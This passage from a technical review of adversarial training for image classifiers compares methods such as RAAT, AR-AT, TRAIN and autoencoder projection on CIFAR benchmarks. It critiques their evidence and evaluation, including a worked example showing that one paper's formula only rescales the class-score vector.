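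Unlike the definition, the penalty applies to the final predictions rather than the hidden layers. When the blend consists almost entirely of one version, the penalty pushes the network to give the attacked image the same prediction as the clean one, much as TRADES does. Such lopsided blends are common because the method draws the proportions from a distribution that favours the extremes. Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty makes the network's output closer to linear, but only as ε approaches zero, where the attack disappears.

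RAAT improves only slightly on PGD training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 83.69% accuracy on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, it reached 58.53% and 25.65%, compared with 56.56% and 25.02%. An earlier method, Cons-AT, achieves most of this improvement by requiring similar predictions for two attacked versions of the same image, without blending or weaker attacks. It reached 83.42% and 47.72% on CIFAR-10, and 58.53% and 25.39% on CIFAR-100. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between runs.

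With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT no longer had a clear advantage over PGD training in clean accuracy (87.54% against 87.49% on CIFAR-10 and 59.89% against 59.95% on CIFAR-100). Its AutoAttack accuracy was still higher, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. When Wang and colleagues added RAAT to a stronger recipe with weight averaging, its robust accuracy was about two points higher than that of plain PGD training with weight averaging, but its clean accuracy was up to 0.7 points lower.

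These results don't show that better alignment caused the improvement, because the experiments measured accuracy but not how closely the hidden layers follow the equation. RAAT requires more computation than PGD training because it attacks two versions of each image for the penalty.

### Projection, neighbour removal and dummy classes

In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues place an autoencoder trained on clean images in front of the classifier, expecting it to move attacked images back toward the data manifold. For a ResNet-18 with PGD training on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.45% to 82.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 82.34%.

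The robust accuracy is not comparable with the others because it was measured on the assumption that the attacker does not know about the autoencoder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who does know could target the classifier and autoencoder together and greatly weaken the defence. They propose keeping spare autoencoders to swap in.

The paper's results suggest that secrecy offers limited protection. On AutoAttack images transferred from a separate ResNet-34, the network with the autoencoder had only 63.96% accuracy, compared with 61.94% for ordinary PGD training. On images transferred from a different architecture, VGG-16, the autoencoder slightly lowered accuracy. The method therefore provides no good evidence that restoring the manifold gives robustness, and it does not recover clean accuracy.

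Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, try to separate the classes more directly. For each image, they find the nearest image of another class and aim to remove the component that the two have in common. Their formula is

z̃ = z − λ · (z·z\* / ‖z‖²) · z

where z is the image's vector of class scores, z\* the neighbour's, and λ the strength of the removal. However, this only multiplies z by a number. Suppose z = (3, 1), z\* = (1, 2) and λ = 1. The formula gives (1.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as before. Actually removing the component along z\* would give (2, −1), which is perpendicular to z\*.

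The correction therefore changes how confident the network is about each training image but doesn't remove the shared direction. Singh and colleagues report robust and clean accuracy competitive with leading methods on four datasets, but an improvement could come from the changed confidence, so it would not show that separating neighbours helps.

Dummy-class training lets clean and attacked images of the same object belong to different classes. It gives each real class an extra "dummy" class for attacked images that are hard to fit, and converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" at test time. This could let the network keep clean cat images apart from attacked ones in the latent space. It also complicates testing, because an attack that only lowers the "cat" score may move the image into "dummy cat", which still counts as correct. A reliable attack has to lower both scores, so an ordinary AutoAttack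 result could overstate the network's robustness.

### Better geometry or another point on the trade-off?

The table compares the main methods under AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR limit of about 8/255. Each method and its baseline come from the same set of results, because baselines vary widely between studies.

| Method and baseline | Dataset and network | Baseline: clean / robust | With the method | Change in points |
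|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN, TRADES | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.72% / 53.40% | 87.07% / 54.70% | +1.4 / +1.3 |
| TRAIN, TRADES | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 58.61% / 25.94% | 67.47% / 28.95% | +8.9 / +3.0 |
| AR-AT, TRADES | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.33% / 51.75% | 90.89% / 50.77% | +6.6 / −1.0 |
| AR-AT, TRADES | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 57.61% / 26.88% | 72.51% / 24.18% | +14.9 / −2.7 |
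| Friendly training, PGD | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.17% / 51.69% | 87.97% / 47.48% | +2.8 / −4.2 |
| TART, PGD | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 81.76% / 35.89% | 83.73% / 36.58% | +2.0 / +0.7 |
| RAAT, PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% | +0.8 / +1.2 |
| RAAT, PGD | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% | +2.0 / +0.6 |

The TRADES weight β provides a rough standard for judging these changes. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, lowering β from 5 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 6.0. Friendly training trades robustness for clean accuracy at a similar rate, so it mostly reaches another point on the same trade-off. AR-AT also loses some robustness with the larger network, but its gain in clean accuracy is five to seven times its loss in robust accuracy, a far better ratio than changing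 β would normally achieve.

Weight averaging raised AR-AT's results with this network to 90.06% clean and 54.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and to 72.37% and 27.31% on CIFAR-100. Both robust accuracies are higher than those of TRADES, but the TRADES networks did not use averaging. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging alone added six points to the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training.

Together, the TRAIN and AR-AT results are reasonable evidence that some of the lost clean accuracy is avoidable and that the treatment of clean representations matters. They do not establish that preserving neighbour relations causes the improvement. Neighbour accuracy closely follows ordinary accuracy, so almost any method that improves clean accuracy would also raise neighbour accuracy. A stronger test would train two robust networks with the same teacher and the same attack, but preserve the neighbour relations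 in only one of them. Adding TRAIN to LBGAT comes close to this.

All the comparisons in the table use small images and networks with at most about 48 million weights. Waseda and colleagues also tested AR-AT on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes at higher resolution. AR-AT reached 88.66% clean and 59.28% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.58% and 52.25% for PGD training, so the benefit is not limited to CIFAR images. But it may not extend to the largest robust networks. Many are transformers, which normally use a different kind of normalisation, and Waseda and colleagues say it is unclear whether separate normalisation layers would work in them.
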